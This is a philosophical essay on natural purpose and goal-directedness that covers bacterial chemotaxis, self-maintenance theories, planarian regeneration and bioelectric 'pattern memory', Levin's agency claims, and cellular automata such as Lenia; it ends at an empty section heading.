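In the 1960s, the biochemist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food. Its receptors respond to these chemicals as they do to sugar. Whether the cell has made a mistake depends on what its swimming is for, and we cannot determine that from the receptors or the methyl groups.

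### Purpose from natural selection

Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function helps to explain why it is there. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed this idea into the selected-effects account, which defines a mechanism's function as the effect for which selection favoured earlier copies of it. Mann and Pain (2022), in *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, give the example of the heart, whose function is to pump blood because earlier hearts that did so helped to produce more hearts. Bacteria likewise have receptors because the receptors led their ancestors to food. A cell that swims towards a useless chemical has therefore made a mistake, even though every part of it worked normally.

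Millikan's account also assigns meaning to the signals inside the cell. In her model, a sender produces a signal and a receiver uses it to adjust its own behaviour, and selection has shaped the two to work together. The signal both describes a state of the world and directs the receiver to bring something about. If we apply this to *E. coli*, CheY with phosphate attached means roughly that conditions are getting worse and that the motors should reverse. On this account, the cell does contain a representation, but only of the present trend and the next move.

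Suppose lightning strikes a puddle and, by coincidence, molecules come together as an exact duplicate of a living *E. coli*. (In 1987, Donald Davidson told a similar story about a man.) The duplicate climbs sugar gradients as well as any other cell and starves if it cannot. But it has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects account its receptors have no function, and a defective CheY would not count as malfunctioning.

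Millikan accepts this consequence. Her supporters can say that a theory of biological function only has to fit real organisms, all of which have a history. This is a good defence if the aim is to explain what biologists mean by "function", but it is less convincing as an explanation of what makes a cell's present behaviour purposive, because two cells that differ only in ancestry behave the same way.

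Kypreos (2026), in *From Negentropy to Norms*, also objects that the facts about a trait's past may not settle its function. The receptors of ancestral bacteria led them to molecules of a certain shape, to sugar and to energy, all at the same time. Swimming towards a useless chemical that fits the receptor is a failure if the function is to find energy, but a success if the function is to find molecules of that shape.

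### Purpose from upkeep

The organisational account explains purpose by what a system is doing now. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent is a distinct individual that is a source of its own activity and regulates its interactions with its surroundings by norms that arise from its own need to continue. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, base purpose on self-determination, in which the effects of a system's activity help determine the conditions of its own existence.

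They add that a circle of causes is not enough, because the system has to constrain itself. A constraint is a structure, such as an enzyme or a membrane, that channels a process without being used up by it. A bacterium's membrane keeps its enzymes together, and some of those enzymes make the fats that renew the membrane. We can therefore explain why the membrane is still there by what it does. This explanation has the same form as Wright's analysis, but the loop occurs within the life of a single cell rather than over the history of a lineage.

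On this account, the duplicate bacterium has purposes from its first second, because it maintains itself as other cells do. Swimming towards a useless chemical is a mistake for the duplicate, as it is for any other cell, because it uses energy that the chemical cannot replace.

A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, and its rising gas draws in fresh air. If someone blows on it gently, it recovers. One might exclude the flame by sharpening the idea of self-maintenance, as Busseniers and colleagues do for chemical networks. They call a set of chemicals self-maintaining if all its reactions can run at rates that leave none of the chemicals in decline. The pair of reactions

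$$2a \to b, \qquad b \to a$$

fails this test, because every round trip turns two molecules of $a$ into one. But we can write a flame with a steady supply of fuel $w$ and hot gas $h$ as

$$\varnothing \to w, \qquad w + h \to 2h, \qquad h \to \varnothing.$$

If all three processes run at the same rate, the amounts of fuel and hot gas stay constant, so the flame passes.

Defenders of the organisational account have a better way to distinguish a flame from an organism. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, reports that Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio contrast the minimal self-determination of self-organising systems with the collective self-determination of organisms. In a bacterium, many different constraints maintain one another. A flame keeps itself hot, but it does not make its own wick. Even so, Mossio and Bich call it controversial whether self-organising systems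 sustained by a flow of energy have a simpler form of self-determination. The difference between a flame and a cell then looks like one of degree, which makes it hard to draw a sharp line between having purposes and lacking them.

Reproduction is harder for the organisational account to explain. Laying eggs does nothing to maintain a turtle, and it tires her and exposes her to jaguars. An organisational theorist can say that the self-maintaining system is the turtle's lineage, but this brings back the history that the account was meant to avoid. The selected-effects account does not have this problem.

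### Cells that respond to their own metabolism

If a cell's purposes come from its own upkeep, one might expect its behaviour to depend on how well that upkeep is going. In the usual picture of *E. coli*, however, the receptors respond to sugar outside the cell whether or not the cell can use it. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) point out in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* that every previous simulation was built on this assumption, although experiments had found many cases in which swimming depended on metabolism.

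They simulated a protocell, a greatly simplified cell, whose metabolism directly affects how often it tumbles. It tumbles less when its metabolism is doing well, so it can move towards food without a receptor for food. A cell of this kind ignores chemicals it cannot use. It also tends to leave places where a poison is slowing its metabolism, again without a receptor for the poison.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two mechanisms and found that a simple version of either one fails in some situations. A cell that relies on receptors may starve beside a useless chemical. A cell that relies on metabolism gets no signal from food until it starts to use the food, and may ignore sugar while a shortage of something else limits its metabolism. There is evidence that the bacteria *E. coli* and *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* use both mechanisms. In Egbert's model, a simple switch between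 the two was enough to combine them.

Ashby's homeostat is unharmed when a magnet passes its limit. But the protocell would be destroyed if the quantity that guides it collapsed, so no designer has to decide what counts as failure.

But the programmers did choose how metabolism affects tumbling. With the opposite link, the protocell would flee from food, even though starving would be just as bad for it. Natural selection would soon eliminate real cells built like that. So it seems that upkeep explains why starvation is bad for a cell, while selection explains why cells behave in ways that usually prevent it.

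### The missing beneficiary

García-Valdecasas doubts that self-maintenance explains even why starvation is bad. He holds that purposive behaviour is for the good of someone or something, and that a theory of purpose has to identify this beneficiary. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the beneficiary is presumably the bacterium. The organisational account describes a network of constraints that maintain one another, but in his view it assumes rather than shows that this network is an individual that benefits.

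He illustrates the gap with three kinds of molecule. A speeds up the production of B, B that of C, and C that of A. The set produces more of itself, but no molecule gains anything, because the new As are different molecules from the old ones. He argues that the type of molecule and the set as a whole can't benefit either, because they are only abstractions.

Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist at Berkeley, has tried to fill the gap with a hypothetical molecular system he calls an autogen. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) first distinguish terminal processes from target-directed ones. A terminal process runs until it can go no further, as when sugar dissolves in tea. Self-organising processes are terminal too, because they use up the differences in energy or concentration that drive them. A target-directed process stops before it has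 run down completely, at a state that depends on the system's own internal conditions.

An autogen combines two terminal processes:

- Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other. Left alone, they use up their raw materials and drift apart.
- Molecules of another kind assemble into a closed shell, like that of a virus. Left alone, they become too scarce for the shell to keep growing.

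The catalysts' reactions also release shell molecules as a by-product, so shells grow best where the catalysts are most active. A finished shell keeps the catalysts inside it together but cuts them off from more raw material, so the reactions stop. If the shell breaks where raw material is plentiful, the reactions start again and build a new shell, or even several. The autogen can therefore repair and reproduce itself without a living host.

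Deacon and García-Valdecasas conclude that the autogen has a purpose and is not merely teleonomic, because its target has value for the autogen itself. They call it a minimal form of teleology "that exists for its own sake". They also think the model can be tested, since molecules of these general kinds are common in living things.

The autogen is an ingenious example of how two processes that would each run down alone can preserve each other. It is much less clear whether it has a beneficiary. Its molecules can all be replaced, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas identify what persists as a pattern of constraints. A pattern seems just as abstract as the set of As, Bs and Cs. The target also looks less special because they list a closed shell as one of the terminal states of shell growth. An organisational theorist could reply that the autogen benefits in the same sense as a bacterium, by continuing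 to exist, and that no further beneficiary is needed.

### Goals within behaviour

Staying alive is too general a purpose to explain what makes a particular action succeed or fail. A child who reaches for a toy and misses has failed, but is in no danger. In their 2025 paper *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama therefore look for norms in the organisation of behaviour itself.

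Their account starts with habits, which become stronger each time they occur. A single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of habits that support one another can survive only under certain conditions, as a body can. A goal is a temporary attractor that constrains this web and organises simpler movements. Someone who wants a drink, for example, may reach, lean or stand up, and the goal determines which of these movements are suitable.

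In their view, behaviour has a purpose if it meets three requirements. The goal must mark the start of an action. During the action, the agent must compensate for disturbances or switch to another method. The action must end appropriately, for example when the agent registers success or gives up.

Barandiaran and Rama apply this to an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget. A baby repeatedly finds a toy in place A, then watches someone hide it in place B, and still reaches for A. They explain the error as a failure of coordination between the baby's goals and its patterns of movement. This explanation does not require them to say what reaching evolved for or to assume that the baby's survival is at stake.

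*E. coli* would probably not meet these requirements. It adjusts its tumbling as it swims, but no event marks the start of a search, and nothing in the cell registers that the search has succeeded. This is not an objection to the account, which is meant for animals with nervous systems. But it suggests that a cell can have purposes, in the sense of maintaining itself, without having goals in the sense that a child does.

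### Information that matters for survival

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a way to measure how much a system's survival depends on the information its state carries about its surroundings. They compare what happens to the system with what would happen if the correlation between its internal state and its environment were scrambled, so that each state and each environment occurred as often as before but were paired at random. If the system would then fare worse, the lost information was helping it survive.

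They measure how well a system fares by the entropy $S$ of its state at a later time $\tau$. Entropy is low for a living cell, which stays within a narrow range of states, and higher for a dead one, which can decay in many ways. The value of the information is

$$\Delta V = S_{\text{scrambled}}(\tau) - S_{\text{actual}}(\tau).$$

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a lamp is equally likely to be on or off. One molecule in a cell always matches the side with the food, and another always matches the lamp, so the cell carries two bits of information. It swims to the side that the first molecule indicates. For simplicity, let a living cell have only one possible state and a dead one 1,024 equally likely states. With the correlations intact, the cell always lives and the final entropy is zero. If someone scrambles the first molecule, the cell dies half the time,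 and the entropy is

$$1 + \tfrac12 \times 10 = 6 \text{ bits}.$$

Scrambling the second molecule makes no difference. Only one of the cell's two bits is what Kolchinsky and Wolpert call semantic information.

Unlike the free-energy description of a system that keeps to its probable states, the measure distinguishes a bacterium from a stone. The temperature inside a stone is correlated with the weather, but scrambling that correlation would not shorten the stone's existence, so the stone's semantic information is zero. However, someone has to choose the system and the time $\tau$, and low entropy is not quite the same as being alive, since a bacterium frozen in ice varies less than a swimming one.

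### Upkeep before inference

Supporters of the organisational account also use it against the free-energy principle. Mann and Pain tried to combine selection and free energy by arguing that any system that persists by active inference far from equilibrium has a proper function in Millikan's sense. Their argument helps only if we can tell which systems persist in that way. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a probabilistic steady-state description.

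They draw on a 2025 book by the philosopher Kathryn Nave. As they report her argument, a Markov blanket cannot explain why a living boundary exists, because using one to pick out an organism already assumes the organisation that keeps the organism together. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, whereas a blanket is a statistical feature of someone's model. Nave also objects that accounts of active inference tend to start with a model already in place and explain only how the organism adjusts it.

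López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore reverse the order of explanation, first finding out whether a system produces the constraints it depends on and only then describing it in terms of Markov blankets and inference. This deals with a puzzle from Pearson's 2026 simulations of Gray-Scott spots, in which an empty patch of chemicals needed a thinner band around it than a spot did to count as having a Markov blanket. The patch maintains nothing, so on this approach one would not ask what it infers.

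In place of a single test for agency, they distinguish four conditions:

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the constraints it needs, while exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings | A flame or a vortex, whose order depends on constraints it does not make |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states that keep it viable | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a goal that someone else has set |
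| Agency | Uses its own internal organisation to adjust its dealings with its surroundings in the light of possible futures | Fixed feedback, as in a thermostat |
| Open-endedness | Changes what it can sense, do or need | Adjusting numbers within a fixed set of options |

The conditions are not stages that every system passes through. An ordinary machine can pursue a goal without being autonomous, and a chemical system can reproduce without being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson do not restrict agency to living matter, although they think today's machines still get their goals from people.

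*E. coli* easily meets the first two conditions. Whether it has agency is less clear, because its chemical memory records only the past. López-Díaz and Gershenson borrow from the philosopher Mark Bickhard the idea that each choice of action presupposes something about the world, and can therefore be wrong. A longer run presupposes that what lies ahead will help the cell survive. If the cell is swimming towards a useless chemical, this is false, and the cell bears the consequences of the error, whatever its ancestry. But a thermostat's response also presupposes something, so the difference must lie in who bears the consequences of the error or who made the mechanism.

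López-Díaz and Gershenson propose several measures to make such judgements testable. One measures how much better we can predict a system's action if we know its internal state as well as its surroundings and history. In the memory formula for swimming cells, past concentrations completely determine the rate of tumbling, so knowing the internal state doesn't improve the prediction and the cell scores zero. A more specific version tests whether knowing internal variables as well as present conditions helps to predict future survival, and whether disrupting those variables makes the system act less well. *E. coli* should do much better on this version, because its methyl groups and the present concentration together indicate whether it is heading towards food. Whether a bacterium counts as an agent therefore depends on the version used. López-Díaz and Gershenson call their programme preliminary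 and insist that no single measure is enough.

Their test for autonomy is more straightforward. An investigator chooses a phenomenon, a boundary and a time scale, damages one of the constraints involved, and sees whether the system restores it. The investigator has some discretion in these choices, but the outcome does not depend on how the investigator describes the system. For example, a bacterium can replace some lost receptors, but a flame cannot replace its wick and goes out without it.

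## The regenerating flatworm and whether its target is stored

Planarians are small freshwater flatworms that can regrow a lost head. Biologists have cut them in almost every way imaginable, and *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (Lobo, Beane and Levin, 2012) reports that a complete worm regrew after most of the cuts.

A piece from the middle of a worm has to grow a head at one wound and a tail at the other. Dividing stem cells called neoblasts supply the new tissue. In *Dugesia japonica*, a gene typical of tails is already active at the rear wound two days after the cut. The old tissue also changes shape to fit a smaller body. Growth and remodelling stop when the worm is complete.

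Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, uses "target morphology" to mean the anatomy at which regeneration stops. He thinks the worm's tissue stores this target and that experimenters can rewrite it. Alternatively, the worm may store no target and just stop changing when it reaches that shape, as a ball stops at the bottom of a bowl.

### Two heads after three days in octanol

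Every cell has a voltage across its membrane. Channels called gap junctions let ions pass between neighbouring cells, so the cells affect one another's voltage. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues in Levin's laboratory cut the heads and tails off worms. They kept the trunks for three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, then moved them to spring water. Three weeks after the cut, 25 per cent of nearly 600 trunks had a head at each end, 72 per cent looked normal and about 3 per cent had no eyes.

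Octanol washes out of the worms within a day, and it leaves their DNA sequence unchanged, according to Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015) in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*. But its effect lasts. When Durant and colleagues cut both heads off each of 100 two-headed worms in plain water, all 100 grew two heads again. The same happened in later rounds, until the worms were too small to cut.

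Durant and colleagues took 155 of the worms that looked normal after the drug and cut them again in plain water, in some cases eight weeks after the first cut. Of these, 23 per cent grew two heads. The rest still looked normal, but produced two-headed worms in about the same proportion when cut again. Durant and colleagues call the normal-looking worms "cryptic"; researchers would normally assume that the drug had failed to affect them. If a quarter of the one-headed worms grow two heads at each cut and never change back, a fraction $0.75^n$ still have one head after $n$ cuts, or about 24 per cent after five.

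Cryptic worms looked the same as untreated ones. They had the same head and tail tissues, the same activity in the head and tail genes that the team checked, and a similar distribution of dividing cells. The team found a difference using a voltage-sensitive dye. In untreated worms, cells near the head are depolarised, meaning their insides are less negative than those of cells near the tail. The cryptic worms that later grew two heads also had depolarised tails.

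The team then tried to reverse the effect with SCH-28080, a drug that blocks an ion pump and makes planarian cells more negative inside. They cut 102 two-headed worms and treated them with the drug, and 34 per cent grew back with one head. These worms kept growing a single head through at least four more rounds of cutting, while all the controls kept growing two. The same treatment reduced the proportion of cryptic worms that grew two heads to 1 per cent.

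This is good evidence that voltage affects how many heads a worm grows, but weaker evidence that the worm stores that information as voltage. The dye shows only the outermost 50 micrometres or so of tissue, and Durant and colleagues acknowledge that an undiscovered gene might also differ. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that SCH-28080 can make ordinary worms of this species regenerate without any head, so its effect is not specifically to produce one head. The persistence of the one-headed form after treatment is more telling.

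### Tadpoles that correct their faces

Tadpoles of the frog *Xenopus laevis* can repair some facial defects without being cut. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012) described this in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*. They disrupted a proton pump in embryos, and many of the tadpoles had deformed faces, but some of the deformities disappeared as the tadpoles grew. Levin (2023) emphasises in *Bioelectric networks* that the displaced organs took unusual paths and moved different distances to form a normal frog face.

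Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, produced defects in four other ways and measured the faces at two stages before metamorphosis. Embryos exposed to the drug thioridazine became tadpoles with box-shaped heads. The angle of their nostrils from the midline differed from normal by more than 10 degrees on average at the first stage and by less than 3 at the second. The position of the corners of the mouth became statistically indistinguishable from normal. The share of these tadpoles with severe defects in the facial cartilage fell from over 60 per cent to 13 per cent.

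If each nostril moved through a fixed angle as the head grew, one that started 10 degrees out of place would finish 10 degrees out of place. So the movement must depend on the nostril's position, or on something related to it.

The correction has limits. A tadpole with two misshapen eyes might greatly improve one and not the other. After a fourth treatment, the drug ICI 118,551, at least 90 per cent of the tadpoles had severely malformed or missing cartilage at every stage. Pinet and colleagues conclude that tadpoles at this age can reshape cartilage but cannot make a missing piece. This doesn't count against a stored target, because a tadpole could have one and still be unable to make the cartilage it needs.

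### A memory or a switch

Levin's case for a stored target rests mainly on the cryptic worms. Such a worm has one head, but something in its body makes a second head possible after the next cut. Its present anatomy therefore does not determine its future anatomy. Durant and colleagues infer that the voltage pattern, which they call a "pattern memory", stores the shape for future regeneration. *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories*, a 2016 review, similarly argues that many tissues besides the brain can keep a record of past experience in their electrical circuits.

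The rival reading is that the worm's shape is an attractor of interactions among its cells, and no part of the worm stands for that shape. The cryptic worms rule out this reading if the worm's state includes only its anatomy, but not if it also includes voltage. Similarly, Ashby's homeostat seemed to change its own rule only to someone who watched the magnets and ignored the switches.

A simple equation shows how a brief treatment can have a lasting effect. Let $v$ be the electrical state of the tail, with $-1$ for an ordinary tail and $+1$ for a head-like one, and suppose that

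$$\dot v = v - v^3.$$

The tail stays in whichever state it reaches. If a drug pushes $v$ from $-1$ to $0.1$ and then washes out, $v$ keeps rising to $+1$ and stays there. Pushing $v$ back below zero restores the ordinary tail. The equation thus reproduces both the persistence and the reset, although it contains no description of a worm.

The value of $v$ can be called a memory in the sense that it preserves an effect of the drug, just as a light switch stays where someone leaves it without its position being a picture of a lit room. Durant and colleagues describe the voltage pattern as a switch with several stable positions. In their model, a signal from the front of the worm normally prevents a head from forming at the rear. The depolarised tail of a cryptic worm blocks this signal, so after a cut, head growth and tail growth compete, and the outcome is random. On this account, a cryptic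 worm has lost the signal that reliably produced one head, and has not stored an instruction to grow two.

The tadpoles' faces can also improve without a stored layout. Suppose that an organ at position $x$ experiences equal pulls towards neighbours at $a$ and $b$:

$$\dot x = (a - x) + (b - x).$$

An organ with neighbours at $a$ and $b$ settles halfway between them, at $(a+b)/2$, wherever it starts. With neighbours at 0 and 10, it comes to rest at 5. If someone moves the second neighbour to 12, the organ comes to rest at 6. The organ corrects its own displacement, but where it settles depends on its neighbours' positions.

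### Experiments that could separate the two readings

One has to intervene to find out whether the flatworm's target is stored. Watching normal regeneration cannot show this, just as watching the two water tanks could not show which one had a number stored in it.

The most direct test would be to impose a voltage pattern that no drug has yet produced. An experimenter could give one side of a worm a head-like voltage, leave everything else alone and predict what would grow after a cut. If many different patterns each produced the matching anatomy, the voltage would work like a thermostat's dial. If the worm only took one of a few forms, the voltage would be selecting among attractors. Emmons-Bell and colleagues found more than two forms when they used octanol on another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, which grew heads like those of several other species. But the result varied at random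 from worm to worm, so the experimenters were not choosing the shape. Durant and colleagues could not add ion channels to planarian cells, but hoped that light-controlled channels would eventually allow more precise experiments.

Another test is to change the cells and leave the voltage pattern alone, which is like widening the drain in a tank. If the tissue works towards a stored shape, it should find another way to build it. Levin describes how newts with abnormally large cells build kidney tubules of the usual size from fewer cells. When the cells are extremely large, a single cell bends around itself to form the tube. This compensation is not enough to show that the target is stored, because the overflow pipe also held its tank's level when the drain changed, without a stored number.

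A stored target also needs a mechanism that compares it with the body. If biologists blocked this mechanism, the target would remain but growth would no longer stop in the right place. If they faked a mismatch in a healthy worm, it should start remodelling. Nobody seems to have found such a mechanism in the tadpoles. *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025) notes that earlier work left unclear how the animals detect a defect.

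The cryptic worms are hard to reconcile with the idea that the tissue constantly compares the body with a stored target. They can spend weeks with one head and a voltage pattern that supposedly stores two, and they grow a second head only after someone cuts them. A defender of the stored target can say that the tissue uses it only after an injury. That is possible, but it makes the voltage pattern less like a thermostat's dial, which affects the heating all the time.

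The evidence so far supports a lasting and reversible switch that affects how many heads grow. It is still an open question whether the tissue stores a shape in any richer sense.

### Levin and Resnik's case for mental vocabulary

Levin thinks biologists should go beyond talk of switches and describe tissues as agents with goals. He and the bioethicist David Resnik defend this view in a two-part article. The first part, from 2025, reviews older theories of purpose and the experiments. The second, *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik 2026), sets out a framework called the Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere, or TAME.

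Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and intelligence, following William James, as the ability to reach a goal by different means. Intelligence comes in degrees, and the minimum is persistence despite difficulty and plasticity about where one starts or which goal one pursues. A thermostat meets this minimum but a piece of granite does not, so they deny attributing minds to all matter. Higher degrees add such things as learning, planning, consciousness and morality. They do not claim that a planarian's tissue is conscious.

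Levin and Resnik think experiments should settle how much mental vocabulary to use. A clock responds only to mechanical intervention, while a dog responds to rewards and a person to arguments. They want researchers to try different methods on a tissue and see which gives the best control for the least effort. They cite an experiment in which a 24-hour treatment led a vertebrate to regrow a leg over a year and a half. Because nobody had to direct each cell, they infer that the cells could solve much of the problem themselves.

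Meeting this criterion shows that a tissue has a good deal of organisation of its own, but it is less clear that the criterion detects goals. A match can start a fire that burns for weeks, and a small push can set off an avalanche, though neither process has a goal. A leg is far more orderly than either, but an argument that relies on this difference depends on the order of the result rather than the ratio of effort to effect.

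Levin and Resnik also make two different claims. The first is that a goal exists wherever the tools of control theory or behavioural science give good prediction and control. This is close to Dennett's view, and a pure attractor could meet the standard. The second is that the planarian's stored pattern is an example of mental representation. This is a claim about what is inside the worm, and talk of goals could be useful even if it were false.

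They answer the objection that electrical connections among cells explain everything by comparing the worm to a computer. The equations of electromagnetism could describe a computer entirely, but it would be absurd to conclude that algorithms do not exist. The analogy is a good defence of higher-level explanation in general, but in the worm's case it assumes the point at issue. We know that computers run programs because programmers can write new ones and get the results they specify, whereas so far Levin's group has mainly moved worms between a few forms.

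### Which living things are candidates for having goals

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, separate whether a system might have a goal from whether describing it in terms of goals helps to explain it. They complain that biologists, including Levin, do not always make clear whether they mean that a system has goals or only that it behaves as if it did.

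Their test for candidates is to imagine moving an entity from its usual position to a random place in its normal environment, and to ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. Most whole organisms could, as could many cells and even a beehive moved to a new field. A gene could not, because it needs the machinery of the cell around it, and neither could an organ, unless a surgeon reconnected it. If something survives only in a particular place within a larger system, any goal is better ascribed to the larger system. Like theories that ground norms in self-maintenance, the test depends on whether the thing can keep itself going.

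By this test, a tadpole's eye has no goal of reaching the right place, although the tadpole might. Bourrat and Barron also regard tissues as poor candidates, since a skin graft dies without a blood supply. They mention planarian grafts as a success, and planarians seem to be more than a minor exception. A planarian trunk in a dish of water can survive and become a whole worm, so it seems to pass the test. But the test only identifies candidates, and they deliberately leave aside whether a candidate represents a goal.

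They also accept that goal talk can be useful for things that fail the test. "The heart is for pumping blood" summarises what would otherwise take a book about muscle, nerves and the flow of liquids. Goal talk can also suggest hypotheses, but it can leave out important details. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, and this description hid how much the workers collectively control her. Similarly, "the worm remembers two heads" would lead a reader to expect two heads from a cryptic worm every time, but this happens only about one time in four.

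### Testability, redundancy and fruitfulness

DiFrisco and Gawne state their objection in the title of a 2025 article, *Biological agency: A concept without a research program*, which Bourrat and Barron cite as a defence of biology's traditional caution about goals. The underlying worry is that claims about goals may be untestable, and the octanol experiment shows why. One can say that the drug rewrote a treated trunk's goal if it grows two heads, that the goal survived if it grows one, and that the trunk failed to reach its goal if it grows no eyes. Unless the goal can be identified before the worm grows, any result is consistent with the claim that it has one.

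Levin and Resnik agree that nobody should attribute intelligence to a tissue just because it looks clever. They require experiments that disturb the system and reveal specific abilities, and they expect some attributions to fail. The voltage dye helps meet the objection because it shows a difference before the cut. But Levin and Resnik's broader standard is whether a way of thinking leads to discoveries, which they say takes decades to judge. A critic could fairly ask for a quicker test, such as a contest in which one team trains a tissue with rewards, another alters its genes or chemistry, and both say in advance what they expect to achieve.

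Another objection is that agency is redundant. For the worm, the argument would be that gap junctions, voltages and competing patterns of growth already explain the results, so a goal adds nothing. Durant and colleagues' own model supports this to some extent, because its "memory" consists of a signal and the cells' response to it.

Levin and Resnik reply that a mechanism can explain a result afterwards without having led anyone to look for it. They say that experimenters made discoveries of this kind by treating tissues as if they had memories and could solve problems. For example, someone who thought the drug had simply failed on the cryptic worms would have no reason to recut them, since they look normal. Thinking of regeneration as guided by memory gives an experimenter a reason to do so.

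This is a strong argument for allowing such language in the laboratory. It is a weaker argument that the language is literally true, because Bourrat and Barron also value goal talk as a source of hypotheses but treat it as a way of speaking. It is also hard to know what biologists would have found without goal talk. Durant and colleagues quote T. H. Morgan, an early geneticist who also studied regeneration. Without needing mental vocabulary, Morgan had suggested that differences in electrical potential might explain which end of an animal grows a head, and that animals with a head at each end could be used to test this.

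### Patterns from a non-physical space

Levin and Resnik had said that their approach was compatible with materialism and did not assume irreducible minds. In September 2026, however, Levin published a much more contested thesis. *Ingressing Minds* (Levin, 2026) argues for "non-physicalist models of mind" and proposes that bodies take their form partly from patterns in a non-physical space, which also contains the truths of mathematics. Levin suggests that some of these patterns are static, like facts about numbers, that others are active enough to be kinds of minds, and that a mind is related to its body as mathematical facts are related to physics.

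His argument starts from engineered living things that had never existed before. Natural selection did not specifically shape their bodies or behaviour, so he asks where their abilities come from. He thinks biologists can investigate the space of patterns experimentally and says a research programme has already begun.

The lack of a history of selection does not imply that anything non-physical is at work. The circulating pattern in heated oil has no such history either, and ordinary physics accounts for it. A mathematician can prove things about that pattern, but the proofs do not make the oil move. Levin would need an experiment whose result depended on whether the patterns existed outside the physical world, not just on whether they described it well.

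Neither the planarian experiments nor the case for a stored target depends on this thesis. If the tissue does store a shape, it stores it in something physical that an experimenter can alter, such as the voltages of its cells.

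## Digital creatures and whether purpose must be designed in

Somebody has written every rule in a computer simulation, whereas biologists do not know all the rules that a flatworm's cells follow. This makes it easier to ask how much of a simulated creature's apparent purpose came from its maker. But even someone who knows all the rules may be unable to predict what they will produce.

### Determined but unpredictable

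The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. Five living cells in the right arrangement form a "glider". It regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, even though the rules contain nothing about gliders or movement.

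No program can determine, for every finite starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out. Conway showed how to build a computer out of gliders and other patterns, and how to make it destroy itself when it finishes a calculation. A program that always predicted extinction correctly could therefore determine whether any given calculation would finish, which Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no program can do. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that used it to predict the second program's own behaviour and then did the opposite, running for ever if it was predicted to stop and stopping if it was predicted to run for ever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

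The Game of Life is nevertheless deterministic, so the same pattern always has the same future. Anyone can find out whether a pattern is still alive after a million steps by running it that long. But there is no general shortcut to running the pattern, and if it never dies, running it may never show this.

The weather is unpredictable for a different reason. Small errors in our knowledge of its present state grow quickly. If an error doubles at every step, it is about a million times larger after twenty steps. In the Game of Life, we can know the starting pattern exactly and still have no general way to predict what will eventually happen to it.

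If a simulated creature surprises its programmer, we learn that she did not specify the behaviour directly, but not that the creature has a purpose. Unpredictability is not a sign of purpose, since a lottery machine is unpredictable too. Determinism does not rule out purpose either. Babcock and McShea (2024) argue in *Agency as Internal Control* that determinism would not undermine agency, because agency depends on how much of the control over behaviour lies inside the agent.

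### Patterns that survive collisions

Lenia is a continuous version of the Game of Life in which cells take values between 0 and 1. At each step, a cell's value rises or falls depending on the values around it. Some patterns glide across the grid, but the ones people had found by hand often died when they ran into something. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to find rules that produce tougher patterns.

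The researchers designed the obstacles by hand and let the search choose the starting pattern and the numbers that define the rest of the rules. To score a choice, the program ran the grid for 50 steps and compared the result with a disk at a target position. It then worked out how small changes to the numbers would affect the score, and adjusted the numbers to improve the score. The first targets were close to the starting point. Later ones were further away, so that only faster patterns could reach them in time, and eventually they lay among randomly placed obstacles.

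A pattern scored well if it formed a compact blob in the right place at the right moment, and badly if it fell apart or spread across the grid. The search therefore also selected for survival, at least for 50 steps and among obstacles of that kind.

Hamon and colleagues ran the search ten times, and nine of the runs found at least one moving pattern that survived more than 95 per cent of its obstacle tests. In total, the searches produced 486 settings with moving patterns, of which 261 met this standard. The same number of trials with random settings produced 30 moving patterns, of which 20 met it. The search therefore found 13 times as many tough patterns, but mainly because it found many more that moved. Of its moving patterns, 54 per cent met the standard, compared with 67 per cent of the random ones. The random sample is small, and slower patterns may also have run into fewer obstacles.

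The best patterns also did things that the score had never rewarded. They nearly always survived on grids with as many as 48 obstacles, and they got past hand-drawn walls and dead ends. They kept their form when only some of the cells updated at each step, and when the experimenters changed the patterns' scale. Each pattern had developed alone, but some attracted one another or reproduced when placed together. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise could still destroy them.

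A pattern has no sense organs or central controller. It responds to an obstacle only because the collision deforms it, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch. It also does not contain the target. The target disk was part of the scoring procedure, which is not used after the search ends, and nothing makes a pattern stop if it passes the disk's position at step 50.

### Programs that copy themselves

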